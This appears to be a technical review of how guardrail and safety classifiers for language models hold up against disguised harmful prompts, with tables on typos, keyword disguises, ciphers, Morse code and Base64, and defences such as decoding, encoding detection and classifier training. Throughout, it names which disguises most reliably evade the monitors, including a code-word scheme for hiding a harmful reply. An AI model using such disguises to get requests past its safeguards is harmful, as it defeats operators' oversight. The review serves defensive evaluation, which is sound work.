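Bassani and Sanchez gave 15 models the same harmful prompts in plain and disguised form, much as Christodorescu and Jha had tested virus scanners. Thirteen were guardrail models from Meta, IBM, Google, Nvidia and an academic group. The other two were the same general model, Mistral 7B, with two different sets of instructions for judging prompts. Many AI services probably rely on the models in the study. In February 2025, Meta's Llama Guard series made up 87% of guardrail downloads from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and Llama Guard 3 8B alone made up 56%.

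### Fifteen models and 200 prompts

The harmful prompts were the 100 in SimpleSafetyTests, a public collection of blatantly unsafe requests. Another 100 safe prompts served as a control. The researchers applied four groups of transformations:

- typos: five kinds of slip, based on neighbouring keys on a US keyboard
- keyword disguises: six kinds, such as leaving out the vowels or using look-alike symbols
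- ciphers: a letter-shift cipher, Morse code and numeric character codes
- veiled wording: a handwritten version of each prompt that hints at the request

For the first two groups, software picked out the keywords in each prompt, and the researchers altered only those words.

For each group with several variants, the row called "best" (for the attacker) in the study's results gives the group's worst-case miss rate. The table compares two of the models with the median of all 15.

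| Form of the unsafe prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B | Granite Guardian 3 8B | Median miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Typos, best kind per prompt | 20% | 2% | 39% |
| Keyword disguises, best kind per prompt | 32% | 2% | 51% |
| Veiled wording | 32% | 7% | 34% |
| Ciphers, best kind per prompt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's text gives 30% for Llama Guard 3 8B under keyword disguises, but its table gives 32%. The table lists 30% for the next model, an Nvidia version of Llama Guard, so the 30% in the text is probably a copying error.

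The most effective typo lowered the detection rate of every model outside IBM's Granite Guardian series by at least 19 percentage points. The researchers count any drop of 10 points or more as severe.

The drop in Llama Guard 3 8B's detection rate varied widely within each group. Splitting the keywords in two raised its miss rate to only 2%, while removing their vowels raised it to 22%. The model missed all 100 unsafe prompts in Morse code, 74 in the letter-shift cipher and 71 in character codes. An attacker who avoided ciphers but could choose among all the other disguises would get between 32 and 84 of the 100 prompts past the model, depending on how much the misses in the three groups overlap.

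Twelve of the 15 models missed every unsafe prompt in at least one cipher. Zhang and colleagues similarly found in *Unread or Unenforced?* that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard blocked almost nothing written in true ciphers.

### Harmless prompts in the same disguises

Granite Guardian 3 8B has much lower miss rates than the other model in the table, but miss rates don't account for safe prompts flagged by mistake. In the letter-shift cipher, for example, Granite Guardian flagged 96% of the unsafe prompts and 95% of the safe ones.

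The detection rate minus the false alarm rate measures how well a model still distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. The difference is 100 points for a perfect detector and zero for one that flags both kinds equally often, such as one that flags every prompt or none.

| Form of the prompts | Granite Guardian 3 8B: detection − false alarms | Llama Guard 3 8B: detection − false alarms |
|---|---|---|
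| Plain | 100 − 1 = 99 | 99 − 0 = 99 |
| Typos (wrong key) | 99 − 27 = 72 | 87 − 2 = 85 |
| Vowels removed from keywords | 99 − 59 = 40 | 78 − 2 = 76 |
| Look-alike symbols in keywords | 100 − 92 = 8 | 90 − 21 = 69 |
| Letter-shift cipher | 96 − 95 = 1 | 26 − 3 = 23 |
| Morse code | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Character codes | 100 − 100 = 0 | 29 − 48 = −19 |

Granite Guardian has the higher detection rate in every row except Morse code, where both models score zero. Yet in the four rows from typos to the letter-shift cipher, Llama Guard is better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. Granite Guardian's 1-point difference on the letter-shift cipher comes from a single prompt and is well within sampling error, so flagging 95% of prompts at random would have done about as well.

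The model seems to have a fixed response to each cipher. It let everything in Morse code through and blocked everything in character codes. With character codes, Llama Guard flagged more safe prompts than unsafe ones, possibly because some surface feature, such as length, differed between the safe and unsafe sets.

Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate treats one percentage point of missed harm as equal to one point of false alarms, which rarely suits an operator whose users are mostly harmless. Dividing the detection rate by the false alarm rate gives the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful. For the letter-shift cipher, that factor is 96/95, or about 1.01, for Granite Guardian and 26/3, or about 9, for Llama Guard. If one enciphered prompt in a thousand were harmful, roughly 1 in 1,000 of Granite Guardian's flags would be correct, compared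 with about 1 in 120 of Llama Guard's. The Llama Guard estimate is rough because it depends on only three false alarms.

Three models still caught some unsafe prompts when the attacker could choose the cipher, with worst-case miss rates of 43%, 50% and 89%. However, each also flagged at least 94% of the safe prompts in two of the three ciphers, so most of their apparent resistance came from flagging nearly everything.

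Some of the study's detection rates have no matching false alarm rate. The researchers did not write veiled versions of the safe prompts, so Granite Guardian's 93% detection rate on veiled requests could mean that it recognizes the harm in them or that it flags indirect language in general. The safe prompts also have no "best" row, which is reasonable because nobody looks for a disguise that gets a harmless message blocked. The worst-case detection rates therefore have to be compared with the false alarm rates for individual disguises.

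The choice of safe prompts also matters. Bassani and Sanchez's safe prompts, in plain form, caused almost no false alarms in any model. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, where the harmless prompts covered the same topics as the harmful ones, WildGuard flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts in plain text. It flagged only 25 of 100 harmful prompts whose letters carried extra accent-like marks. Because that 25% is below its false-alarm rate on plain text, it does not show that WildGuard recognised a quarter of the disguised harmful prompts.

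The same arithmetic applies when the language model itself refuses requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, call the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests the "harm gap". In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, a gap of 82 points. When the requests were written in look-alike letters with a note about the encoding, it refused 99% of both, so it no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, even though it refused more of the harmful ones than before.

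Another model, Qwen2.5 7B, refused 91% of the disguised harmful requests and 30% of the disguised harmless ones. Llama would score 8 points higher than Qwen on a test with only harmful requests, but Qwen's harm gap is 61 points larger.

### From a missed prompt to a harmful answer

Bassani and Sanchez warn against treating good scores in their study as proof of robustness. The test used 100 blatantly unsafe prompts, so it can expose a weakness, but a model that passes might still fail on subtler requests. All the prompts were in English. Because of hardware limits, they mainly tested models of up to 10 billion parameters. They did not test closed commercial classifiers such as OpenAI's moderation service.

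A prompt that gets past a guardrail model may not produce a harmful answer, because the language model behind the guardrail must also interpret the prompt correctly and comply with it.

Ordinary typos rarely prevent understanding. David and colleagues compared three language models' answers to clean prompts with their answers to prompts containing a few typos. A language model judge rated 82% to 96% of the answers equivalent, depending on the model and the type of prompt. The share fell to 50% to 76% when the researchers altered every second word. So when light typos cause a classifier to miss a message, the intended reader can usually still use it.

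Models' own refusals give some further protection. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested five open models on harmful requests written in Base64, in a letter-shift cipher or without vowels. The models gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the requests on average. Nearly all of these answers were to requests without vowels, where the average was 3.5% and Llama 3 8B reached 9%.

The rates for the two encodings are low partly because small models often can't read the encoded text. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, none of the four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could read Base64. Larger models can, so these low rates may not apply to them.

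Llama Guard 3 8B missed 22% of prompts with vowels removed from the keywords, and Llama 3 8B answered 9% of requests without vowels. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that about 2% of harmful requests would get through both safeguards, but this is valid only if the failures are independent and the two tests are comparable.

A classifier and the language model it protects are unlikely to fail independently. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares four classifiers on the same 647 requests at three levels of bluntness. At the least blunt level, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the requests that the language model refused but only 4% of those it answered. The classifier therefore added little protection, and assuming independence here would underestimate the share of harmful requests that get past both.

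### Newer classifiers in 2026

The studies from 2026 suggest that typos now reduce detection rates much less, at least for detectors built on large general models. Indirect wording and encoding still cause large drops.

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) is the clearest counterexample to the older results on typos. It covers 12 setups for monitoring AI agents, most based on general models such as Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B. Typos changed the false alarm rates by between −4.4 and +1.3 percentage points. The detection rate rose by 1.3 points for Llama 4 Maverick and fell by 2.6 points for TS-Guard, a smaller specialised model. In Bassani and Sanchez's earlier study, each kind of typo lowered Llama Guard 3 8B's detection rate by between 5 and 12 points.

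An attacker who can try each item both with and without typos may still gain more than these changes in overall rates suggest.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compares 15 guardrail models on Russian requests disguised in eight ways, including transliteration, inserted symbols and text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. The table shows five of the models. Qwen3Guard comes from Alibaba, Nemotron 3.5 from Nvidia, and the HiveTraceGuard-Pro model from the researchers' own company.

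| Model | Detection rate, plain | Detection rate, disguised | False alarm rate, plain | False alarm rate, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57% | 62% | 2% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 62% | 84% | 7% | 24% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 92% | 85% | 3% | 5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 90% | 84% | 9% | 11% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 95% | 87% | 2% | 13% |

The disguises lowered the detection rates of 12 of the 15 models by 6 to 19 points. The other three, all Llama Guard models, detected more harmful requests when the requests were disguised but also raised more false alarms. This effect was much milder in Llama Guard 4 than in Granite Guardian. Llama Guard 4's detection rate rose by 22 points and its false alarm rate by 17, so it still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

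The plain and disguised sets contain the same 345 harmful requests, so their detection rates can be compared fairly. The changes in false alarm rate are less reliable because the plain set also contains thousands of harmless requests that the researchers didn't disguise. In a separate run, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's false alarm rate rose about 12 points, from 1.6% on the full plain set to 13.9% on the disguised requests. But the rate was already 5.3% on the plain versions of those same requests, so disguising them raised it by less than 9 points.

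The figures for disguised requests are also averages over the eight disguises, some as mild as writing everything in capitals. HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 12.3% of disguised harmful requests overall in that run, but 30.7% of those rewritten in informal language. The researchers wrote these test sets themselves and used them while developing their model, so their model's row is the least reliable in the table.

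Indirect wording had a much greater effect in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the requests in their bluntest form and 40% in their least blunt form. Llama Guard 3's rate fell from 94% to 15%. Most of each drop came after the middle level of bluntness, at which Qwen3Guard still flagged 89% and Llama Guard 3 flagged 77%.

Lowering the threshold would recover only part of this loss, because Qwen3Guard's AUROC fell from almost 100% on the bluntest requests to 85% on the least blunt. Catching most of the indirect requests would therefore mean more false alarms.

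The same source reports separately on 344 requests that the language model answered in some wordings but not others. The table shows how many of these each classifier let through at a level where the model answered.

| Classifier | Requests let through, out of 344 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 93% |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 71% |
| WildGuard | 177 | 51% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 153 | 44% |

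OpenAI's classifier did best, but it let through more than 40% of the requests that the model had not refused.

The baseline detection rates, measured on undisguised prompts, may also be inflated because the classifiers are already familiar with public test prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard 8B classified 91% of prompts from public benchmarks correctly but only 34% of new ones. The two sets contain different prompts, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of disguising a prompt.

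*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 18 guardrail models, including Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, against ten attack strategies. Encoding prompts with methods such as Base64 or a letter-shift cipher remained the most damaging strategy. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. On the language models' final replies, YuFeng-XGuard 8B scored 86% over the whole test but 35% when the prompts were encoded. PolyGuard 8B fell from 84% to 30%.

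These scores can't be converted into detection rates, because F1 also depends on how many of the replies are harmful. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of harmful replies and flags 10% of harmless ones. If half the replies are harmful, its F1 score is 90%. If only 5% are harmful, it falls to 47%, even though both rates are unchanged. The small language models that wrote the replies may have failed to decode many of the prompts and so produced fewer harmful answers, which could explain part of the fall in F1.

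*Reflex-Guard* (2026) introduces a fast classifier that caught 7 of 100 harmful prompts in Base64, but all 100 when software decoded the text first. Detection rates can also differ widely between classifiers, even when the encoded text is easy for people to read. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 of 100 harmful prompts written in full-width letters (the wide versions of Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting), while WildGuard blocked none.

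*SinoGlyphBench* (2026) extends the comparison to Chinese, testing 12 language models as moderators of text with altered characters. The alterations increased both misses and false alarms. The increases persisted whether the researchers resampled the test items or the models, so they probably aren't due to a few unusual items or one weak model.

None of these 2026 tests gives both a detection rate and a false alarm rate for Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard on prompts in a true cipher. The safe prompts in *TRACE*, for instance, are ordinary, unencoded conversations.

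## Does decoding the input first, or training on transformed examples, restore the rate?

An operator can try to recover the lost detections by normalising every input, or rewriting it into one standard form before the detector classifies it. For example, a spam filter can convert look-alike letters to a single alphabet. Normalisation can restore the detection rate completely, but only for transformations that someone has listed and knows how to undo. Alternatively, the operator can train the detector on transformed examples, which may also help with transformations nobody listed.

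### Why a standard form works

Let *n* be the normaliser and *d* the detector that classifies its output. Suppose that every transformation *t* in a set *T* satisfies

*n*(*t*(*x*)) = *n*(*x*)

for every item *x*. The detector then receives the same text whichever version the sender chose, so

*d*(*n*(*t*(*x*))) = *d*(*n*(*x*))

and the verdict can't differ between versions. The worst-case detection rate over *T* equals the detection rate on unchanged items. This holds for any detector that always gives the same verdict on the same input, so it can also serve as a certificate.

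Changes in capitalisation are the simplest to undo. The word "lunch" has 32 spellings if each of its five letters can be upper or lower case. A normaliser that converts everything to lower case turns them all into "lunch", so a filter that recognises that spelling will then catch all 32.

If every version of an item is reduced to the same standard form, the detector gives them all the same verdict, but that verdict can be wrong. A detector that misses the standard form also misses every disguised copy. A normaliser can also remove differences that matter. For example, converting text to lower case makes "Polish" and "polish" identical. If a harmful and a harmless item end up with the same standard form, the detector must misclassify one of them.

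### Normalisers for network traffic

Ptacek and Newsham had shown that a network monitor often can't predict how the target machine will interpret ambiguous traffic. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed removing the ambiguity before the traffic reaches either the monitor or the target. Their normaliser sits on the line into an organisation's network and rewrites the traffic so that the monitor can interpret it the same way the target does.

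For example, two packets may carry different letters for the same position in a message. Some machines keep the letters that arrived first, and others keep the later ones. The normaliser can replace the later letters with the earlier ones, so every machine behind it rebuilds the same message.

A monitor could instead follow every possible interpretation. Handley and colleagues give an example in which eight packets carry two candidates for each of four letters, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible words. With 20 such letters there would be more than a million. The monitor could also treat ambiguity as a sign of an attack, but harmless network traffic contains enough similar ambiguities to cause many false alarms.

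Handley and colleagues examined each packet field and found more than 70 possible normalisations, some of which interfere with legitimate use. For example, each packet carries a counter that limits how many machines can forward it, so a packet with a low counter may pass the monitor but never reach the target. The normaliser can prevent this by raising the counter, but doing so breaks traceroute, a standard tool for diagnosing network faults. The researchers consider this a choice for each site to make based on its users and the threats it faces.

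An AI service could copy the design by giving the language model the decoded text instead of the original, so that it receives the same input as the guardrail model. This would also break some legitimate uses, such as a request to repair a damaged Base64 file, where the model needs the original. The comparison is imperfect because a language model, unlike a network target, doesn't follow fixed rules and may decode something that the normaliser left alone.

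### A normaliser for malware

*Software Transformations to Improve Malware Detection* (Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues, 2007) describes software that undoes three disguises before a virus scanner examines a file. It puts reordered instructions back in the order they run, deletes inserted instructions that do nothing, and runs packed programs in a simulated computer until they have unpacked themselves.

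Decoding can't always recover the original. Suppose a program adds 1 to a number, and a disguised copy adds 1, subtracts 1, adds 2 and subtracts 1. Deleting the first two steps leaves "add 2, subtract 1". Deleting the last three steps, which cancel out, leaves "add 1". Both versions still add 1. The software always deletes the longest stretch that does nothing, so all copies should end up the same.

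The standard form may therefore differ from the original virus, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that scanner makers would have to take their signatures from normalised copies. For the same reason, a learned classifier should train on normalised text.

The researchers used ten viruses to make 712 reordered variants and 570 variants with inserted junk. The table shows how many variants the scanners detected at the heaviest level of disguise without the normaliser.

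| Disguise | McAfee | Sophos | Norton | ClamAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered instructions | 40.7% | 10% | 67% | 75.5% |
| Inserted junk | 25% | 7.5% | 69% | 76.5% |

With the normaliser, all four scanners detected 100% of the variants in both rows, as the argument implies they should when the normaliser handles every transformation in the test. Without it, detection rates had fallen less for Norton and ClamAV because some of their signatures match a virus's data, which neither disguise changes.

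Unpacking 90 packed variants raised their detection rates considerably, but not to 100%. Some signatures depended on the address where a program starts running, which sometimes differed in the unpacked copy. Detection became reliable once the researchers corrected the address by hand. ClamAV also lacked signatures for some of the unpacked viruses, so even perfect normalisation would not have helped it detect them.

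These tests measured detection of virus variants but not false alarms on harmless programs. The method was also slow. Reordering and unpacking each took about 10 to 20 seconds, and removing junk took much longer because the software had to prove that the code did nothing, which no program can do in every case. When the software couldn't prove it, it left the code in place, so junk containing loops could survive.

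### Where the argument stops

The equation *n*(*t*(*x*)) = *n*(*x*) is guaranteed only for transformations in *T*. A normaliser that decodes only Morse code and Base64 leaves text in a third encoding unchanged, so the classifier is no better at classifying that text than it was without the normaliser.

Senders can also apply several transformations in succession. With ten types, up to three layers and repeats allowed, the number of possible sequences is

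1 + 10 + 10² + 10³ = 1,111

where the 1 stands for leaving the text unchanged. A fourth layer would raise the total to 11,111. If a decoder can recognise the outermost layer each time, it needs only three steps to remove three layers. If it can't, it may have to try every sequence and have the classifier judge all the results.

Classifying every candidate decoding creates more chances for a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts and its mistakes on the 1,111 candidates are independent, it would flag at least one candidate for 1 − 0.999¹¹¹¹, or about 67%, of harmless messages. Real mistakes wouldn't be independent, since most wrong decodings are similar gibberish, but an operator would still need a much stricter threshold, which would cause the classifier to miss more harmful messages.

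Some texts have more than one valid decoding. Shifting every letter of "cheer" seven places along the alphabet gives "jolly", and a normaliser that receives "jolly" cannot determine which word the sender meant. Longer messages rarely have this problem, because only one shift is likely to produce sensible English. The word "oven" is also valid Base64, although it decodes to meaningless bytes.

Despite these limits, decoding has an advantage over rejecting all encoded text, because the classifier can check the decoded content and let harmless data through.

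### Decoding in front of AI classifiers

Decoding produced the clearest gain in *Reflex-Guard*, where it raised the detection rate on harmful Base64 prompts from 7% to 100%. The system looks for Base64 in a prompt, decodes it and adds the word "DECODED". A small language model then turns the prompt into a list of 384 numbers, from which a classifier calculates the probability of harm. Decoding raised the average probability for the encoded prompts from 0.09 to 0.63, above the threshold of 0.25. The search and decoding take less than a tenth of a millisecond.

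The developers knew the encoding in advance and wrote a decoder for it, so the test shows only that a decoder works on the encoding it was built for. The classifier could also have reacted partly to the "DECODED" label. Checking this would require a control group of encoded harmless prompts, and the developers report no results for such prompts.

The false alarm figures for ordinary prompts are also inconsistent. The paper reports that the highest score of any harmless test prompt was 0.027, so none should have crossed the 0.25 threshold. But the precision and recall it reports for the best classifier imply that about 124 of the 2,000 harmless prompts, or 6%, did.

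At the same threshold, *Reflex-Guard* missed all 60 prompts that used a different disguise, placing the request inside a harmless-looking frame. Its software can recognise some of these frames but cannot rewrite them as plain requests. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60, but the developers chose that value after seeing the scores.

In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of decoding from that of training. They put a decoder in front of Llama Guard 3 8B to handle three transformations they had chosen beforehand: Base64, a letter-shift cipher and translation into Zulu. For the cipher, the decoder tries the possible shifts and uses a language detector to find one that produces English.

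They also fine-tuned the guardrail model on 940 harmful prompts, disguised in the same ten ways as the test prompts, including the three that the decoder handles. The table shows how much each part contributes across all ten. The false alarm rates are for 2,000 ordinary, undisguised prompts and are calculated from a combined score in the paper.

| System | Detection rate, disguised prompts | False alarm rate, plain prompts |
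|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B alone | 57.7% | 0.1% |
| With the decoder | 76.2% | 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.3% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.1% | 1.1% |

The decoder alone added almost 19 points, presumably all from the three transformations it can undo. If so, it raised the average detection rate on those three from about 13% to about 75%. Llama Guard detected 81.6% of the same prompts in plain form, so decoding recovered most of the loss. The full system detected 98.7% of prompts in Base64, 84.9% in the cipher and 76.3% in Zulu. This order makes sense because Base64 has an exact inverse, the cipher requires a guess at the shift, and machine translation can change the meaning.

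Fine-tuning gives a higher total than decoding because it covers all ten kinds of disguise, but it also accounts for nearly all of the added false alarms. False alarms could be much more frequent on disguised harmless prompts, which the researchers did not test. According to Yang and colleagues' description, every fine-tuning example was a disguised harmful prompt with the answer "unsafe". A model could label every example correctly by flagging anything that looks disguised, as Granite Guardian seemed to do with character codes.

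The decoder adds about 38 milliseconds, or 11%, to the guardrail model's 333. It spends almost all of that time trying the cipher's shifts.

### Flagging text that looks encoded

A system can also detect that a text is encoded without decoding it. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) does this by dividing the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. Encoded text scores lower than ordinary English because the tokeniser cuts it into shorter pieces.

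In one example, a 613-character English passage takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. A letter-shift cipher leaves the length unchanged but raises the count to 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The method flags text below that tokeniser's threshold of 2.92, so it flags only the enciphered version. This check adds almost no computation, since the text has to be tokenised for the language model anyway.

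Zychlinski and Kainan tested nearly 20,000 English prompts in plain form and in five encodings, including Base64, binary code and reversed text. Between 99.7% and 99.9% of the verdicts were correct, depending on the tokeniser. Unlike a decoder, the method doesn't require knowing the particular encoding. But they chose each threshold using the same prompts and encodings they measured accuracy on, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic, and they don't show how well the method works on other encodings.

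Accuracy is also a poor measure of false alarms here because about five in six test prompts were encoded. An accuracy of 99.8% means about 240 errors. If all of them were on plain prompts, the false alarm rate would be about 1.2%.

These are errors in recognising encoded text, not harm, so an operator who blocks everything the method flags will also block harmless encoded data. Passing flagged prompts to a decoder or a slower classifier would be more sensible. The method also works badly on Chinese and Arabic unless a second tokeniser identifies text in those languages first.

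The method would not detect code words. If two people agree that "umbrella" means "lunch", a message about umbrellas still has a normal number of characters per token.

### Training on transformed examples

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most extensive tests of a classifier trained on transformed text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, it permits explaining school chemistry and forbids buying restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote requests and replies of both kinds, so the researchers had labelled examples without collecting them from users.

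They enlarged this collection by translating and paraphrasing the examples, varying the instructions around them, and applying known jailbreaks, alone and in combination. These changes should preserve the meaning, so each altered copy can keep its original label. They also used another language model to generate further attacks from descriptions of known ones, and added large pools of harmless requests and replies to limit false alarms.

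Training on transformed examples makes the classifier more likely to give *x* and *t*(*x*) similar scores for each transformation in the training data. It doesn't make the two inputs identical, as a normaliser does, so the classifier can still flag one and miss the other. But what it learns from one transformation may carry over to others, so Sharma and colleagues tested their classifier on attacks held out of the training data.

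The system has one classifier for requests and another for replies. After each token, the reply classifier updates its score for whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply once the score reaches a threshold. A harmful reply therefore gets through in full only if its score stays below the threshold at every token, but a long harmless reply also has many chances to trigger a false alarm.

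Anthropic tested two versions in different ways, and their results are easy to confuse:

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Test | People trying to defeat it | Automated attacks kept out of training |
| Amount of testing | Over 3,000 hours (estimate) | Not measured in hours |
| Result | No one got all ten forbidden questions answered in enough detail | Over 95% of attacks refused, against 14% without classifiers |
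| Refusals of ordinary requests | Much higher than in the later version | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Added computing cost | Not the aim of this version | 23.7% |

For the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a domain. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Under a stricter standard, which required detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody got answers to more than six of the ten questions.

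Fewer than 5% of the automated attacks succeeded against the later version, compared with 86% against the unguarded model. The first figure measures the whole system, so the blocked attacks include those that the language model would have refused by itself. Sharma and colleagues did not run the 3,000-hour test on this later version, which uses less compute and is more permissive.

A fault in the surrounding software caused one apparent success against the prototype. The classifier correctly flagged the reply in time, but the software could still send up to 128 more tokens after a flag, so the participant received part of the harmful text.

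### Why it helps to read the reply

A classifier that reads only requests has to recognise harmful content under every transformation that the language model can decode. The reply is often much easier to classify. If someone sends a harmful request in an obscure cipher and the model answers in plain English, the harmful content in the answer is already in a form that the classifier handles well, so nobody has to list the cipher beforehand.

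This advantage disappears if the sender asks for a disguised reply. The reply classifier can still decode some disguises, such as Base64, but not a code whose key is only in the request. Suppose a user asks a model to write "garage" for "oven" and "car" for "bread", and the model replies that the car should stay in the garage for 40 minutes. A classifier that receives only the reply would classify this as advice about parking. Anthropic anticipated this problem in 2025 and trained the request classifier to block attempts to set up such a code, but a sender may be able to spread the instructions through a long and otherwise innocent text.

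Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that both weaknesses could defeat the earlier design. They replaced the separate classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which judges the reply, as the model writes it, together with the request. With access to the list of code words, this classifier can recognise that the sentence about the garage is about baking.

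Disguising both the request and the reply makes the model's answers less accurate. On a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one such method and to 49% with another. The gap between the two methods matters more than either figure because it suggests that senders could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic again paid people to attack the systems, this time with eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Testers found 13 such methods in 695,000 queries to the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate.

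That comparison rests on very few cases. If both systems were equally easy to defeat, chance would produce a difference at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this made much difference. The times also favour the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 methods got all eight questions answered, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' estimates. Only one method did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

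The four complete successes also qualify the earlier result, in which thousands of hours of red-teaming produced none. The prototype tested in 2025 refused far more ordinary requests, whereas Anthropic set the thresholds for the new comparison so that only 0.1% of conversations in a public collection would be refused. A classifier that flags less is easier to get past, so a red-teaming result, like a detection rate, applies only to the threshold used in the test.

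### Lower cost and fewer refusals

The exchange classifier takes about 50% more compute to run than the separate classifiers. To reduce this, a smaller classifier examines every exchange first and passes on only those that look suspicious, roughly 10% of the traffic. The smaller classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the exchange classifier. Screening 100 exchanges therefore takes about as much compute as 43 runs of the exchange classifier (33 for the smaller classifier and 10 for the exchange classifier itself), instead of 100.

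The system can stop an exchange only if both classifiers flag it, so the combined detection rate can't exceed the small classifier's rate. Anthropic therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. Its false alarms do little harm, because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

The final version uses a probe on the language model's activations for the first check, and combines a probe with a separate classifier for the second. Probes need very little extra computation because the language model has already computed the activations. They can also benefit from the model's ability to read disguised text, as in He and colleagues' cipher experiment.

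To keep one odd token from triggering a false alarm, the researchers train the probe on its average score over the last *M* tokens:

average score = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / *M*

where *z*ₜ is the score at token *t* and the subscript *m* equals *M*. If nine tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average over all ten is −1, so the single high score doesn't push the result above zero.

The table compares the four systems. The costs follow from the ratios in the paper, with the separate classifiers set to 1.

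| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 1 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 1.5 | 8.8 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 0.28 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Under 0.04 | Lowest of the four |

In a trial on real traffic where its verdicts had no effect on users, the final version flagged 0.05% of exchanges. The 2025 system, by comparison, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Neither paper gives detection rates for individual transformations, so the results can't be compared with Bassani and Sanchez's figures for ciphers or typing errors.

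In over 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, nobody got it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. If successes occur at random, the true rate could still be as high as about one per 570 hours of similar work, at 95% confidence. More skilled attackers could be faster. The paid testers had also failed by this standard against the two-stage system without probes, but experts outside that programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

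## Can a detection rate be certified against a set of transformations?

Researchers use the word "certificate" for two kinds of guarantee. A statistical certificate uses test results from a sample of items to give a lower bound on the detection rate in the whole population, at a stated level of confidence. A certificate for a single input proves that no change the sender makes within a stated limit, including changes nobody has tested, can alter the detector's verdict on that input.

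### A lower bound from a sample

Suppose *T* is a list of 20 forms, including the unchanged form, encodings, and respellings. To estimate the worst-case detection rate over *T*, a tester draws *n* harmful items at random from a population, puts each one into all 20 forms, and counts it as caught only if the detector flags every version.

If the true worst-case rate in the population is *p*, the detector catches all *n* independent items with probability *p*ⁿ. After a perfect score, the one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of *p* for which this probability is 5%:

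lower bound = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Items tested, with no misses | Lower bound on the worst-case detection rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 97.0% |
| 299 | 99.0% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, a classifier that catches all *n* test items could still have a true miss rate as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. One miss in 100 items reduces the lower bound on the detection rate from 97.0% to 95.3%, and a tester who allows for one miss needs 473 items instead of 299 to establish a rate of 99%.

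The 20 versions of an item count as one item, because their verdicts aren't independent. A test of 299 items produces 5,980 verdicts, and treating them as independent would give a lower bound of 99.95% instead of 99%. Similarly, the 2007 malware normaliser enabled four scanners to detect all 712 reordered variants in a test, but those variants came from only ten viruses. Even if the ten had been a random sample of all viruses, the lower bound would be 74%.

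Testing each transformation on separate items takes many more items than testing them all on the same ones. To be 95% confident that ten transformations each have a detection rate of at least 99%, a tester can use 528 items for each, or 5,280 in all, with no misses. But the remaining misses could fall on different items under each transformation, so this result only supports a worst-case rate of at least 90%. If the classifier misses none of the same 299 items under all ten transformations, the tester can be 95% confident that the worst-case rate is at least 99%.

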